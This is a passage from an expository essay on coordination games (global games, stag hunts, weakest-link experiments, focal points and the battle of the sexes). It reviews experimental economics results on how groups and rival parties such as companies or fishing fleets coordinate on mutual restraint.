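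Ben reasons the same way, so both owners proceed at estimates slightly below 1. The argument then repeats from this lower level until it reaches one-half, where an even chance that Ben will restrain makes restraint worth exactly as much as proceeding. The same argument works upwards from estimates below 0, where each owner restrains whatever the other does. Each owner therefore restrains if the estimate is below one-half and proceeds if it is above.

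Suppose the surveyors are never wrong by more than 0.01 and both estimate x at 0.6. Both owners know that joint restraint would be better for them. But for all Anna knows, Ben's estimate could be as high as 0.62, and if it were, he would have to allow that hers might be 0.64. After about twenty such steps, the possible estimate reaches 1, where an owner would proceed regardless. The owners are well informed, but they don't have common knowledge that joint restraint is worth trying.

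Few people reason through twenty steps, but Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that they don't need to. A player who takes her own estimate at face value and treats the other's choice as a coin toss will do what the full argument requires. They also note that van Damme linked this effect of a "grain of doubt" to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack, in which each side may strike because it suspects the other is about to strike for the same reason.

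Adding more parties can make restraint much harder. Suppose restraint works only if all n owners hold back, and Anna's estimate is exactly at the level where she would switch from holding back to proceeding. She has no idea how her estimate ranks among the n, so the chance that it is the highest, and that all the others will therefore hold back, is 1/n. Ten owners will hold back only if proceeding is worth less than a tenth of what joint restraint would bring.

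The result is less harsh when partial restraint is useful. In Morris and Shin's main example, the reward for joining rises steadily with the share of others who join, and the switching point stays at one-half however many players there are.

### What is left for a focal point to do

Under the assumptions of the two-player result, the payoffs and the errors determine the outcome, so making joint restraint a focal point, with a memorable name or an obvious boundary, would not change it. But those assumptions often fail.

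With more than two players, theories of equilibrium selection give different answers. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several of them for a stag hunt. The table below applies their formulas to the case where restraint succeeds only if everyone joins. For each theory, it shows the highest value of the safe option, as a share of the payoff from joint restraint, at which the theory still selects restraint.

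| What a player assumes about the others | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| They all make the same choice (Güth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each is less likely to restrain the more the safe option pays (Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| They have similar but separate estimates (global game) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Each tosses a coin (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

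The theories differ because they make different assumptions about how closely the other players' beliefs and choices are connected, and a focal point can change that connection. When players have more than two options, such as several possible limits, a global game still has a single outcome as the errors vanish. But Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that this outcome may depend on fine details of the errors, which nobody is likely to know in practice.

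What the players are unsure about also matters. In the global game, they are all unsure about the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a hunt in which each hunter has a small, separate chance of coming across an especially tempting hare. A hunter who meets one may leave, but he learns nothing from it about what the others have met, so the doubt doesn't spread. With ten hunters and a 1 percent chance of temptation each, there is a 91 percent chance that none of the other nine is tempted. Everyone else can keep to the stag hunt as long as an ordinary hare is worth less than 91 percent of a share of the stag, compared with 10 percent in the global game. Hunting hare also remains an equilibrium, so the hunters still need a way to settle on one or the other.

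Public information can bring back several equilibria even when everyone is unsure about the same thing. Suppose that Anna and Ben both read a published estimate of x as well as their own surveyors' reports. Write τ for the typical error (the standard deviation) of the published estimate and σ for that of each private report. Morris and Shin show that there is a single outcome for every possible published estimate only if

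σ²(σ² + τ²) ÷ (τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)) ≤ 2π

If the published estimate has a typical error of 0.1, the outcome stays unique only if the private reports have a typical error below about 0.034. Halving the published error to 0.05 lowers that limit by about three quarters, to 0.009. If the private error is above the limit, joint restraint and proceeding can both be equilibria again for some published estimates, and a focal point can help people choose between them. Publishing a good estimate of a shared danger may therefore make coordination possible, but it doesn't guarantee that people will coordinate on caution.

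Even when there is only one equilibrium, a public signal influences people more than its information alone would justify, because each person knows the others have seen it. Morris and Shin cite work by Michael Chwe on advertising during the Super Bowl, the most-watched American football game of the year. Advertisers pay more per viewer there than for smaller audiences. Chwe found that those who pay this premium sell goods such as computers and beer, which people want partly because others have or share them, rather than goods like batteries.

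Talking can help too, but only with some payoffs. In Myerson's game, even an aggressive player does better if his partner is friendly. He would therefore promise to be friendly whatever he intended to do, so his promise is no evidence of his plans, as the game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990. In the mine without gas, an owner who carries on earns 5 whatever the other does, so he gains nothing by misleading the other. Morris and Shin describe a model of this kind in which honest announcements are an equilibrium and lead both players to the efficient outcome.

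### Rabbit or stag

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, argues in *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"* (2019) that people should expect a group to make the safe choice unless someone has arranged a better one. He had often noticed improvements that seemed obvious to him but needed everyone to take part. He would start on one himself, then feel angry when nobody joined in. He came to think that the others were mostly making reasonable decisions, since they had little reason to expect success.

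His main example comes from Duncan Sabien. Five hunters share whatever they catch. If all five hunt the stag, each gains a net 5 units, and if all five hunt rabbits, each gains a net 2. If one hunts a rabbit while the rest hunt the stag, the stag escapes. The four stag hunters then lose 4.4 each, and the rabbit hunter loses 0.4. The hunters also start with different reserves. Alexis has 15 units and could withstand a failed stag hunt. Elliott has only 5, so the same failure would leave him with 0.6, less than the 1 unit he needs to hunt a rabbit the next day.

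Sabien says that these payoffs push the group strongly towards rabbits. The formula for p* shows that this depends on how Elliott thinks about the others. Leaving his reserves aside, he gains 5.4 by choosing stag if the other four do, and loses 4.6 otherwise. He therefore needs to be only 46 percent sure that all four will choose stag, so if he expects them to act as a block, stag is slightly the better bet. If he expects them to decide separately, he needs to be 82 percent sure of each one. His thin reserves mean he needs to be even more confident than these figures suggest.

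Skyrms gives another reason to expect people to hunt hare. In a large population where people meet at random, copy whatever works and occasionally make mistakes, chance sometimes shifts everyone from hare to stag or back. With his payoffs and rare mistakes, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. If people can choose whom to hunt with, though, stag hunters find one another and do well. If partnerships also change faster than habits, the hare hunters gradually copy them.

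Arnold similarly suggests keeping some resources in reserve, doing useful things that don't depend on other people, and building a reputation for being reliable. For a larger project, he suggests asking people to commit and going ahead only if enough of them do.

One reply is that Sabien's hunters could solve much of their problem quite easily. Alexis could give Elliott one unit, or everyone could hunt rabbits for one more day, so that Elliott could survive a failed stag hunt. Many real projects are also less fragile than this hunt, because they still achieve something when one person stays away. Arnold accepts part of this point. He says that if a project needs 100 units of effort, one person can supply all of them, but a new norm fails if people don't adopt it.

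The default also varies by situation. Most people don't steal from their acquaintances, and they can expect others to deal harshly with anyone who does. Arnold acknowledges that some communities have norms that favour hunting stag.

In *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski replies that there are usually several stags and that people disagree about which one to hunt. An incident in Arnold's office fits this. He thought it obvious that everyone wanted more focused meetings, as he did, and tried to shame a colleague whose conversation wandered. The colleague turned out to need wandering conversations to reach decisions he could commit to.

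Arnold's argument also works less well when the usual choice endangers everyone. Hunting a rabbit harms only the people counting on the stag, but carrying on in a gassy mine can destroy both mines. With an even chance of an explosion, a risk-averse Anna would pause if she were only 38 percent sure that Ben would too. But if Ben thinks there is no gas, he expects 10 from carrying on and at most 9 from pausing, so he will carry on whatever she does. If Anna knows this, she will carry on too, even though she thinks the hill has an even chance of exploding.

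## What groups do in weakest-link experiments

If a pact fails as soon as one member breaks it, a larger group needs more trust in each member. Economists have tested how people handle this problem in weakest-link games, coordination games where the lowest contribution sets the result for everyone. Jack Hirshleifer introduced these games in 1983 with an imaginary island called Anarchia, described in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011). Anarchia is flat and has no government, and each citizen builds a dike along their own strip of coast. If the sea comes over one dike, the whole island floods, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dike.

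Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran a laboratory version in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and everyone then learns the lowest number chosen. In dollars, a player earns

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any number that they all choose is an equilibrium, because a player who alone goes one step higher pays 10 cents and gains nothing, while one who goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20.

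Suppose that twelve of fifteen players choose 7, two choose 5 and one chooses 3. The lowest effort is 3, so everyone gets $1.20 before paying for their own effort. After paying for it, the players who chose 7 have 50 cents each, those who chose 5 have 70 cents, and the one who chose 3 has 90 cents. That player earns the most but would have earned $1.10 by choosing 5, so holding the others back was not in her interest. The twelve who chose 7 now have a reason to choose a lower number next time.

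Van Huyck and his co-authors ran seven groups of 14 to 16 people. From the fourth round on, the lowest effort in every group was 1. By the tenth round, 72 percent of players were choosing 1, as Brandts and Cooper (2004) note in *A Change Would Do You Good*. Pairs did far better. Of the 14 pairs who played together throughout, 12 reached an effort of 7, though people whose partner kept changing ended with lower efforts.

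Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collects the fifth-round results from several experiments of this kind:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Payoff dominance favours 7 at every group size, and the individually safe choice is always 1, so neither explains why size matters. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the effect of size to players' uncertainty about what the others will choose. With these payoffs, a player choosing between 1 and 7 should choose 7 if she is at least 50 percent sure that all the others will. In a group of fifteen, she must be about 95 percent sure of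 each of the other fourteen.

The large groups failed even though most of their players tried to cooperate at first. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) ran the game for eight rounds with groups of nine, and about 80 percent of the players chose 7 in the first round. But in three of the four groups somebody chose 1, and the rest soon followed. If each player independently has an 80 percent chance of choosing 7, all nine will do so only 13 percent of the time. On average, these players earned $4.44 over the eight rounds, less than the $5.60 they would have earned if everyone had chosen 1 from the start.

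Blume and Ortmann also ran a version in which the median choice, rather than the lowest, set the result. Fewer than 30 percent of the players chose 7 in the first round, yet players earned $8.76 on average. The maximum was $10.40 in both games. The comparison isn't exact, because the penalties for choosing a different number from the one that set the result also differed. Still, it suggests that a group relying on shared restraint may gain more from a limit that still works after one member breaks it than from persuading a few more members to comply.

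Large groups don't always fall to the lowest choice. Riedl and colleagues ran eight ordinary groups of eight, and three of them held 7, the highest choice, for a stretch in the middle of a thirty-round game. Players in these groups could look up each member's past choices, whereas players in the original experiments saw only the group's minimum.

### Past results as a focal point

After a round or two, the last result is the most obvious guess about the next one, so it becomes a focal point. Weber notes that the large groups that reached 1 never climbed back. More rounds might give people time to climb. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart reported in 1998 that five of six groups reached the top when they played 90 short rounds, compared with one of six that played 10. A larger experiment in Copenhagen did not find this effect. Three of 38 groups of four reached the top in 10 rounds,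 and 4 of 40 did so in 50. This may be partly because the Copenhagen payoffs made high effort a worse bet.

A group may get a run of bad results because its members follow precedent, but Al-Ubaydli points out that it may instead contain risk-averse people who would choose the safe option whatever had happened before. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change what people know about the past.

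Weber did this by growing groups from two people to twelve. Two students played at first, and the others joined on a schedule everyone had seen, nearly always one at a time. In nine sessions, the students waiting to join saw the result of every round, and everybody knew this. In three others, they waited in another room and joined without knowing the earlier results.

The minimum choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve people. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a minimum of 7 when they reached twelve members, three had minimums of 5, 4 and 3, and three had already fallen to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had a minimum of 1 by the time they had eight members. In each of those groups, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 on their first turn.

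There were few groups, and the difference between informed groups and those that started large is only marginally significant when each group counts as one observation. But risk aversion alone doesn't explain why the uninformed groups did so badly. A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s expects another, and the existing members know this, so they have less reason to cut their effort as a precaution.

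Groups can also form a precedent about what happens when they change. In one of Weber's sessions, the minimum fell by one as the group grew, and members began lowering their effort in advance. In a related experiment, a player acting as manager decided when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve people with minimums of 6 and 7.

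Slow growth is harder to use against a danger that many parties can already cause. The waiting players in Weber's experiment received a fixed payment and could not affect those who were playing, so two careful people got the full benefit of their care. But two countries that agree to handle a deadly virus safely are still in danger if ten others handle it carelessly. Weber also acknowledges that the experiment does not show how to help a group that is already large and stuck at the lowest choice.

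### A temporary rise in the reward

Brandts and Cooper studied groups in that position. They put students into "firms" of four for thirty rounds. Each student chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned, in an experimental currency,

200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the firm)

The bonus rate, B, was 6 for the first ten rounds. A student who went from 0 hours to 10 would gain only 10 if the other three did the same, and lose 50 if any of them stayed at 0. To expect a gain, she would need to be 94 percent sure that each of them would choose 10. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

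The researchers then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, and ten rounds later 33 of these had a higher minimum. In the other firms, they paused the game and announced the same bonus again. Students there tried a little harder for a few rounds, but too few did to raise the minimum.

The size of the rise made no clear difference. Among firms that had been stuck at 0, everyone was working 40 hours by round twenty in 7 of the 24 with the largest rise, compared with 8 of the 14 with smaller ones. The largest rise should have worked best, because a bonus rate of 14 lowers the confidence needed in each colleague to 71 percent, while a rate of 8 lowers it only to 86 percent. (Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent for the rate of 14, which doesn't fit their payoffs.) They conclude that the rise worked mainly as a signal. Everyone saw it at the same moment and could expect the others to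 treat it as the time to try again.

Seeing how many hours each colleague had worked also helped. A student who jumped to 40 gave the others a reason to follow, even while somebody else was still at 0. In a companion experiment where students saw only the minimum, far fewer firms recovered. A group trying to restore restraint may therefore need to publish both its worst breach and what its careful members are doing.

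In ten firms, the bonus rate went from 14 back to 6 for the last ten rounds. Eight of them had a minimum above 0 just before the change. Two of these stayed at 40 hours. In the other six, at least one student cut back immediately. Two of those six recovered because the remaining students held steady, and four declined because others cut back too. On average, the ten firms still did better than they had with the same bonus at the start. This is also evidence that precedent matters, because the same people faced the same payoffs both times, although they had more practice the second time.

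Brandts and Cooper compare their firms with Continental Airlines, which recovered in the mid-1990s after introducing a company-wide bonus for punctual arrivals. A late flight ties up gates and staff that other flights need, so one group of employees can waste the efforts of the rest. Because the plan covered everyone, each group knew that the others now had the same reason to hurry. But this is one company with no comparison group, and its management could change everyone's pay at once, while states trying to restrain one another would first have to agree on who pays the bonus.

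### Messages that bind nobody

In Blume and Ortmann's other groups of nine, each player sent a number from 1 to 7 before every round to suggest what they planned to choose. A screen then showed how many people had sent each number. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. A majority isn't enough in a weakest-link game, because earnings depend on the group's lowest choice. But average earnings were also higher with messages, at $7.60 compared with $4.44, and one group earned the maximum.

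About 80 percent of players chose 7 in the first round with or without messages, but messages did affect later rounds. After a round with a low minimum, players without messages have only that minimum to help them predict the next round. Messages also show them that most of the group still means to choose 7, which probably makes them more willing to try again. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that this could work because announcing choices that form an equilibrium makes that equilibrium a focal point.

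Aumann's objection to nonbinding promises applies here too, because a player who plans to choose 4 loses nothing by announcing 7. In practice, 86 percent of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. But in the two groups that failed, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. One of these groups earned only $3.90 on average, less than any group without messages, presumably because some members kept believing the announcements. Pledges of restraint that some parties break may therefore be worse than having no pledges.

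Talking after choices are made seems to help less. Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2023) studied groups that had mostly settled on a poor result. Effort rose only for a while when members could send messages after each round, but it rose substantially when they could instead pay to reduce one another's earnings.

### Choosing whom to play with

Riedl and colleagues let players avoid careless partners altogether. In each of thirty rounds, every player chose an effort and named the people she was willing to play with. Two people interacted only if both agreed. A player's payoff was

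(share of the other players she interacts with) × (usual payoff, using the lowest effort among herself and her partners)

Each player earned 130 points if everyone chose 7 and played with everyone else. Suppose seven people in a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. Each of the seven earns 10 points if she plays with everyone. If one of them drops the eighth player, she plays with six of her seven possible partners and earns 6/7 of 130, or about 111 points. If the eighth player had chosen 6 instead, dropping him would gain her only about one point, and if two players had chosen 6, she would do better to keep both.

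When players could choose their partners, nine of the ten groups of eight reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. The average minimum over the whole game was 6.27, compared with 2.93 in the groups without partner choice. The difference was even larger with 24 players. All three groups without partner choice had a minimum of 1 in every round. In two of the three groups with partner choice, everyone chose 7 from the tenth round until nearly the end, and in the third, a single player occasionally lowered the minimum.

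Players dropped a partner 38.5 percent of the time when that partner had chosen a lower effort than they had and the lowest in their circle. They dropped fewer than 1 percent of partners who had done at least as much as they had. About 72 percent of the lowest contributors raised their effort after being dropped, and other players soon took them back. The player who cut ties earned less in the short run in slightly more than half of cases. By the tenth round, players rarely excluded anyone, so an observer who arrived then would have seen a large group cooperating but not how it enforced the standard.

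The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest-link games* (2016), reports that partner choice helped even when exclusion made no material difference to the excluded player. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result when people could leave groups and groups could merge. Small groups formed around a norm of making full effort and not panicking when the result briefly dipped. They then won over the doubters, and in most communities large, efficient groups prevailed.

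Partner choice had the strongest results of these remedies, but it protects careful members only if the people they exclude can't hurt them. A government can refuse flights from an airport with poor security, but on Anarchia, refusing to deal with the owner of the lowest dike doesn't keep the sea out. The other islanders could stop trading with him until he raised it, but a storm could flood the island first.

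### When failure is expensive

These players risked about a dollar a round. The Copenhagen experiment also compared low stakes with stakes five times as high and found no difference in how well groups coordinated, but even the higher stakes were less than a dollar a round. These results are weak evidence of how a company would behave if its survival depended on the others' choices. If the safe option is in fact safe, risk aversion would make the company's directors more reluctant than students to rely on others.

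Most of the successful groups also had time to fail before they succeeded. Members of Brandts and Cooper's firms spent ten rounds learning to distrust one another before they recovered, and Weber's successful managers had first caused a group to fail. Messages didn't improve results in the first round, and neither did partner choice in groups of eight. Slow growth has an advantage if the first failure could be a disaster and those outside the group can wait, because it starts with a group small enough to succeed immediately.

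But companies and governments seldom leave such decisions to one person. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment by Francesco Feri and co-authors in which each of the five players was a small team. The teams coordinated better than individuals did.

Everyone in these games also earned the most, and the same amount, when everyone chose 7. Real parties can agree that they need a limit and still want different ones. Two fishing fleets may both want to save a cod stock, but the fleet with larger boats will prefer a cap on the number of boats, while the other will prefer a cap on each boat's catch.

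## When the parties prefer different limits

The two fishing fleets face a battle of the sexes, a game in which both sides want to agree but prefer different outcomes. In Schelling's heads-or-tails version, random pairs would have matched 58 percent of the time when the two players' prizes were unequal, compared with 75 percent when they were equal.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that a gap of only 2 percent between the prizes could harm coordination more than the gap between Schelling's prizes of $3 and $2.

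### The Sears Tower and the building across the street

The three economists first asked people in Chicago to imagine playing a game with a University of Chicago student. Each player would go to either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if both went to the same building and nothing otherwise. Ninety percent chose the Sears Tower. In a second version, Player 1 would get $100 and Player 2 would get $101 if they met at the Sears Tower, while Player 1 would get $101 and Player 2 would get $100 if they met at the AT&T Building. Only about 60 percent chose the Sears Tower in this version.

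Those prizes were imaginary, so the economists ran a similar game for real money, with the options labelled X and Y. They told both players in the instructions that it was in their interest to match, according to the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*. The last column of the table below shows how often a randomly chosen Player 1 and Player 2 would match.

| Labels | Prizes for matching on the first label (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 1s choosing it | Player 2s choosing it | Chance of a match |
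|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears or AT&T | $100, $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears or AT&T | $100, $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears or AT&T | $100, $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X or Y | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X or Y | $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X or Y | $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X or Y | $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent gap in prizes left players worse off than if they had tossed coins, which would have matched them half the time. They failed to match because most Player 1s chose X and most Player 2s chose Y, in each case the option that paid their partner more. When the gap was a dollar or more, most players in both roles chose the option that paid themselves more.

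### Why ten cents mattered

Crawford and his co-authors explain both patterns with levels of reasoning. Their level-0 player slightly favors the option that pays her more, choosing it, say, 52 percent of the time, and notices the label only if the payoffs are equal.

In the game with the ten-cent gap, a level-1 Player 1 expects her partner to pick X with probability 0.52. Her expected payoff is $2.60 from X (0.52 × $5) and $2.45 from Y (0.48 × $5.10), so she chooses X, her partner's favourite. A level-1 Player 2 reasons in the same way and chooses Y. A level-2 player expects her partner to reason this way, so she chooses her own favourite.

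With prizes of $5 and $6, X is still worth $2.60 to a level-1 Player 1, but Y is now worth 0.48 × $6, or $2.88. Level-1 players now hold out, and level-2 players give way. The switch comes when the chance that a level-0 player picks her better-paying option equals

higher prize ÷ (higher prize + lower prize)

The threshold probability is 0.505 for the ten-cent gap and 0.545 for the one-dollar gap. The reversal that the economists saw occurs if a level-0 player chooses her own favourite with a probability between the two.

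Two players match only when one holds out and the other gives way. If 70 percent of players are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, they match 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). No mixture of the two levels can raise the rate above 50 percent, as Crawford (2007) shows in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*. On this account, the label has no effect when interests conflict, and players match only because they think to different depths.

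The 70–30 mixture comes within about ten percentage points of the observed choices in all the X and Y games except the one with equal prizes, where it predicts that everyone will choose X. But the economists could choose the level-0 player's leaning after seeing the data, and only a narrow range of values produces this fit.

Other results suggest that people don't always reason this way under conflict. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) describes two games that Marco Faillo and co-authors tested, each with three options and no salient labels. In the first, matching on one option paid the players 10 and 9, matching on another paid 9 and 10, and matching on the third paid 9 each. A level-1 player would never choose the third option, because she could get 10 from another, but 69 percent of people chose it. It was the only option that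 paid both players the same. In the second game, the third option paid 9 and 8 instead. It still stood out from the other two, but only 5.6 percent chose it.

Isoni and colleagues also cite van Elten and Penczynski, who studied players' reasoning directly and found more level-k reasoning in the battle of the sexes and more team reasoning in games with equal payoffs. Conflicting interests seem to make people think less about what would work for both of them and more about what the other person will do.

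### Raising the stakes

People might take more care to coordinate if they had more to lose. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, gave each of 288 students in Norwich a single choice between slips of paper marked A and B. In half of the games, both players would earn the same amount for matching. In the other half, one would earn 20 percent more than the other, and which player earned more depended on the letter they matched on.

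| Lower prize | Chance of a match, equal prizes | Chance of a match, unequal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| £5 | 72% | 50% |
| £15 | 96% | 50% |

When the prizes were equal and £15 was at stake, 47 of 48 people chose A. When the prizes were unequal, raising the stakes made no difference, as the level-k model predicts. A level-1 player's choice depends on the ratio of the two prizes, so multiplying both by thirty does not change it.

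The model predicts individual choices less well. With these prizes, it predicts that about 70 percent of people will choose their own favourite, but only 70 of the 144 (49 percent) did, about what coin tossing would produce. The experiment is good evidence that larger prizes don't make a weak label effective, but weaker evidence about what people are thinking when the label fails.

### Labels that say whose is whose

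*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) tested a cue that, unlike the letter A, suggests who should get what. Two players each have a base on a grid, and each claims discs that lie between the bases. If they claim different discs, each gets the value of what she claimed, but if they claim the same disc, both get nothing. When one disc lies near each base, the obvious division is for each player to take the nearer one. Closeness improved coordination even when the players' interests conflicted, though the conflict still made coordination worse.

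The 2017 experiment used the same kind of grid to test whether the harm comes from knowing too much. In some cases, one disc was worth £10 to a player and the other £11. In others, the values were much further apart. The 118 players sometimes saw all the values, sometimes only their own, and sometimes none. Without full information, they couldn't tell whether they wanted the same division or different ones. Similarly, a company may know roughly what a limit would cost it but have little idea what it would cost a rival.

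| What each player saw | Chance of a match, narrow gap | Chance of a match, wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's values, in conflict | 58% | 52% |
| Only her own values | 52% | 51% |
| No values | 64% | 62% |

The figure was 80 percent when both discs were worth £10 to both players. In all the games in the table, it was about 50 percent or slightly below when neither disc was nearer to either base.

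Isoni and colleagues had expected that hiding each player's values from the other would help. A player who sees only her own values can't use them to coordinate, because her partner doesn't know them, but most players used them anyway. With the wide gap, 82 percent of those who claimed one disc took the one worth more to them. Hiding all the values helped, but did not bring coordination back to 80 percent. Players still knew that the discs might have different values, which may have made some doubt that their partner would take the nearer disc.

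Companies therefore shouldn't expect to agree more easily if they keep the cost of a limit secret from one another. Each company would then know only its own costs, which was the worst of the three conditions.

### Deciding in teams

Teams coordinated better than individuals in the weakest-link game, where everyone wanted the same result. In *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, Sitzia and Zheng (2019) tested whether this holds when interests conflict. They compared 48 individuals with 50 teams of two. Team members first made separate suggestions and then discussed them by text until they agreed. Each member earned as much as an individual would have, so the incentives were the same.

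One game used the grid of discs. The other, adapted from Crawford and his co-authors, used a pie with one red slice and two white ones, and players had to choose the same slice. Random choices would match half the time on the grid and a third of the time on the pie.

| Prizes for a match | Pie, individuals | Pie, teams | Grid, individuals | Grid, teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 70% | 96% | 73% | 88% |
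| £5.10 and £5 | 36% | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| £6 and £5 | 44% | 54% | 55% | 60% |
| £8 and £3 | 42% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| £10 and £1 | 32% | 31% | 48% | 30% |

Teams were much better at finding the red slice when the gap was small. One of the white slices always paid the same as the red one, so players had no reason to prefer it. Individuals still chose that white slice fairly often, but teams rarely did.

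With prizes of £10 and £1, teams did worse than individuals on the grid. Among the teams whose nearer disc was worth £10, 88 percent claimed it, but 76 percent of the teams they faced claimed the same disc, since it was worth £10 to them too. Having a second member may help a team notice the focal point when little is at stake between the sides, but it may also make the team less willing to accept the focal point when that means taking £1 and leaving the other side £10. There were only 25 teams in each role, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a board of directors will settle a serious conflict more easily than one person would.

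### Schelling's reply

Schelling considered the objection that people won't follow a signal that favours somebody else. In his words, "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal". A disadvantaged player who would otherwise get nothing should accept the smaller prize.

That is good advice only if she thinks the other player will follow the signal too. Following it pays her the lower prize if he also follows it, and holding out pays her the higher prize if he gives way. She should follow it if her confidence in him is above

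higher prize ÷ (higher prize + lower prize)

With prizes of £5 and £5.10, the player who gets the smaller prize by following the X needs to be just over 50 percent sure that the other player will follow it too. She needs to be 73 percent sure with prizes of £8 and £3, and 91 percent sure with £10 and £1. Schelling claimed only that people would put aside their own preferences when coordinating mattered much more than which outcome they reached, so the failures with large gaps don't count against him. The failures with the smallest gap do, because players needed hardly any confidence in each other to follow the X and still failed to coordinate.

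One explanation is that the prizes distract people from the label, or make them fear that their partner has been distracted. If so, a more conspicuous label should help. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) tested this by cutting the pie into 2, 3, 7 or 11 slices, with one red slice that stood out more as the number of white slices grew. Going from 2 slices to 11 raised the share of people choosing red by about 20 percent, both with equal prizes and in games like the battle of the sexes. Adding slices mostly made no difference when one outcome was more unequal than another or had a larger total prize, perhaps because players then had other reasons to favour a slice.

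In a second experiment, each person saw all four kinds of pie. The number of slices no longer mattered, and people chose red more often in almost every game than people in the first experiment had. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that people recognised the red slice as the solution when it was obvious, then applied the idea to pies where it was less obvious. If that is right, parties who expect a hard disagreement might benefit from first settling some easy ones by the same rule.

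Real negotiators can usually talk to the other side, which none of these players could do. Isoni and colleagues note in their review of bargaining experiments that Schelling expected incidental details to guide people even when they can talk. Suppose talks end at a fixed deadline and both sides can make a final offer simultaneously. The last move is then a silent game like the ones above. If both sides know how that game would end, neither will accept less beforehand than it would get by waiting.

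### A voice from outside

Schelling gives the example of a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority and makes some drivers wait longer than others, but even those drivers do better than they would in the jam. Drivers obey because they expect the others to obey.

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law can work in the same way. People may obey a law because they fear punishment or respect the body that made it, but a public law also shows them which of several equilibria to expect. When the law gives the other road priority at a junction, a driver may stop more to avoid a collision than to avoid a fine.

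The junction is a hawk–dove game, in which each player would like to insist while the other gives way:

| | Insist | Give way |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Give way** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The game has two equilibria in which the players choose definite actions, and in each, one player insists and the other gives way. McAdams and Janice Nadler tested his theory with a game of this kind in 2005. Before the players chose, a third party with no power over their payoffs pointed to one of the two equilibria. This made the players more likely to reach that equilibrium, even when a mechanical spinner had picked it.

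Robert Aumann formalized the general idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. Each player receives a signal recommending an action, and no player can gain by ignoring it as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light, for example, shows red to one road and green to the other, and a driver who sees red does better to stop because she expects the cross traffic to go. Players can also see the same signal, such as a coin toss that determines whether both should choose X or both should choose Y.

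An announcement could succeed where the X on the page failed, even though both are public signals. Nobody had told the players that the X was a recommendation, so each had to guess whether the other would treat it as one. A speaker who names one outcome to both players removes some of that doubt. A coin toss also gives each side the same chance of getting its favourite, which could make the losing side less inclined to resist.

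If two speakers announce different outcomes, the parties must first coordinate on whom to follow, and each will prefer the speaker whose outcome favours it. Like any other focal point, an announcement also can't solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Ten boats or twelve

Suppose two companies, Harrow and Pell, fish the same bay. Both want a limit on the number of boats each may send out, but Harrow prefers 10 and Pell prefers 12. Each has to send the harbour authority a number by Friday, and competition law forbids them to discuss it. If the numbers match, that limit binds both companies. If they differ, there is no limit this year. Compared with no limit, each company gains £6 million from its preferred limit and £5 million from the other company's.

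If Harrow and Pell have nothing to guide them, one equilibrium is for each to name its own favourite limit with probability 6/11, or about 55 percent. Harrow then expects £2.73 million from naming either limit, because 6 × 5/11 equals 5 × 6/11, and the same holds for Pell. They name the same limit with probability 2 × 6/11 × 5/11, which is just under half.

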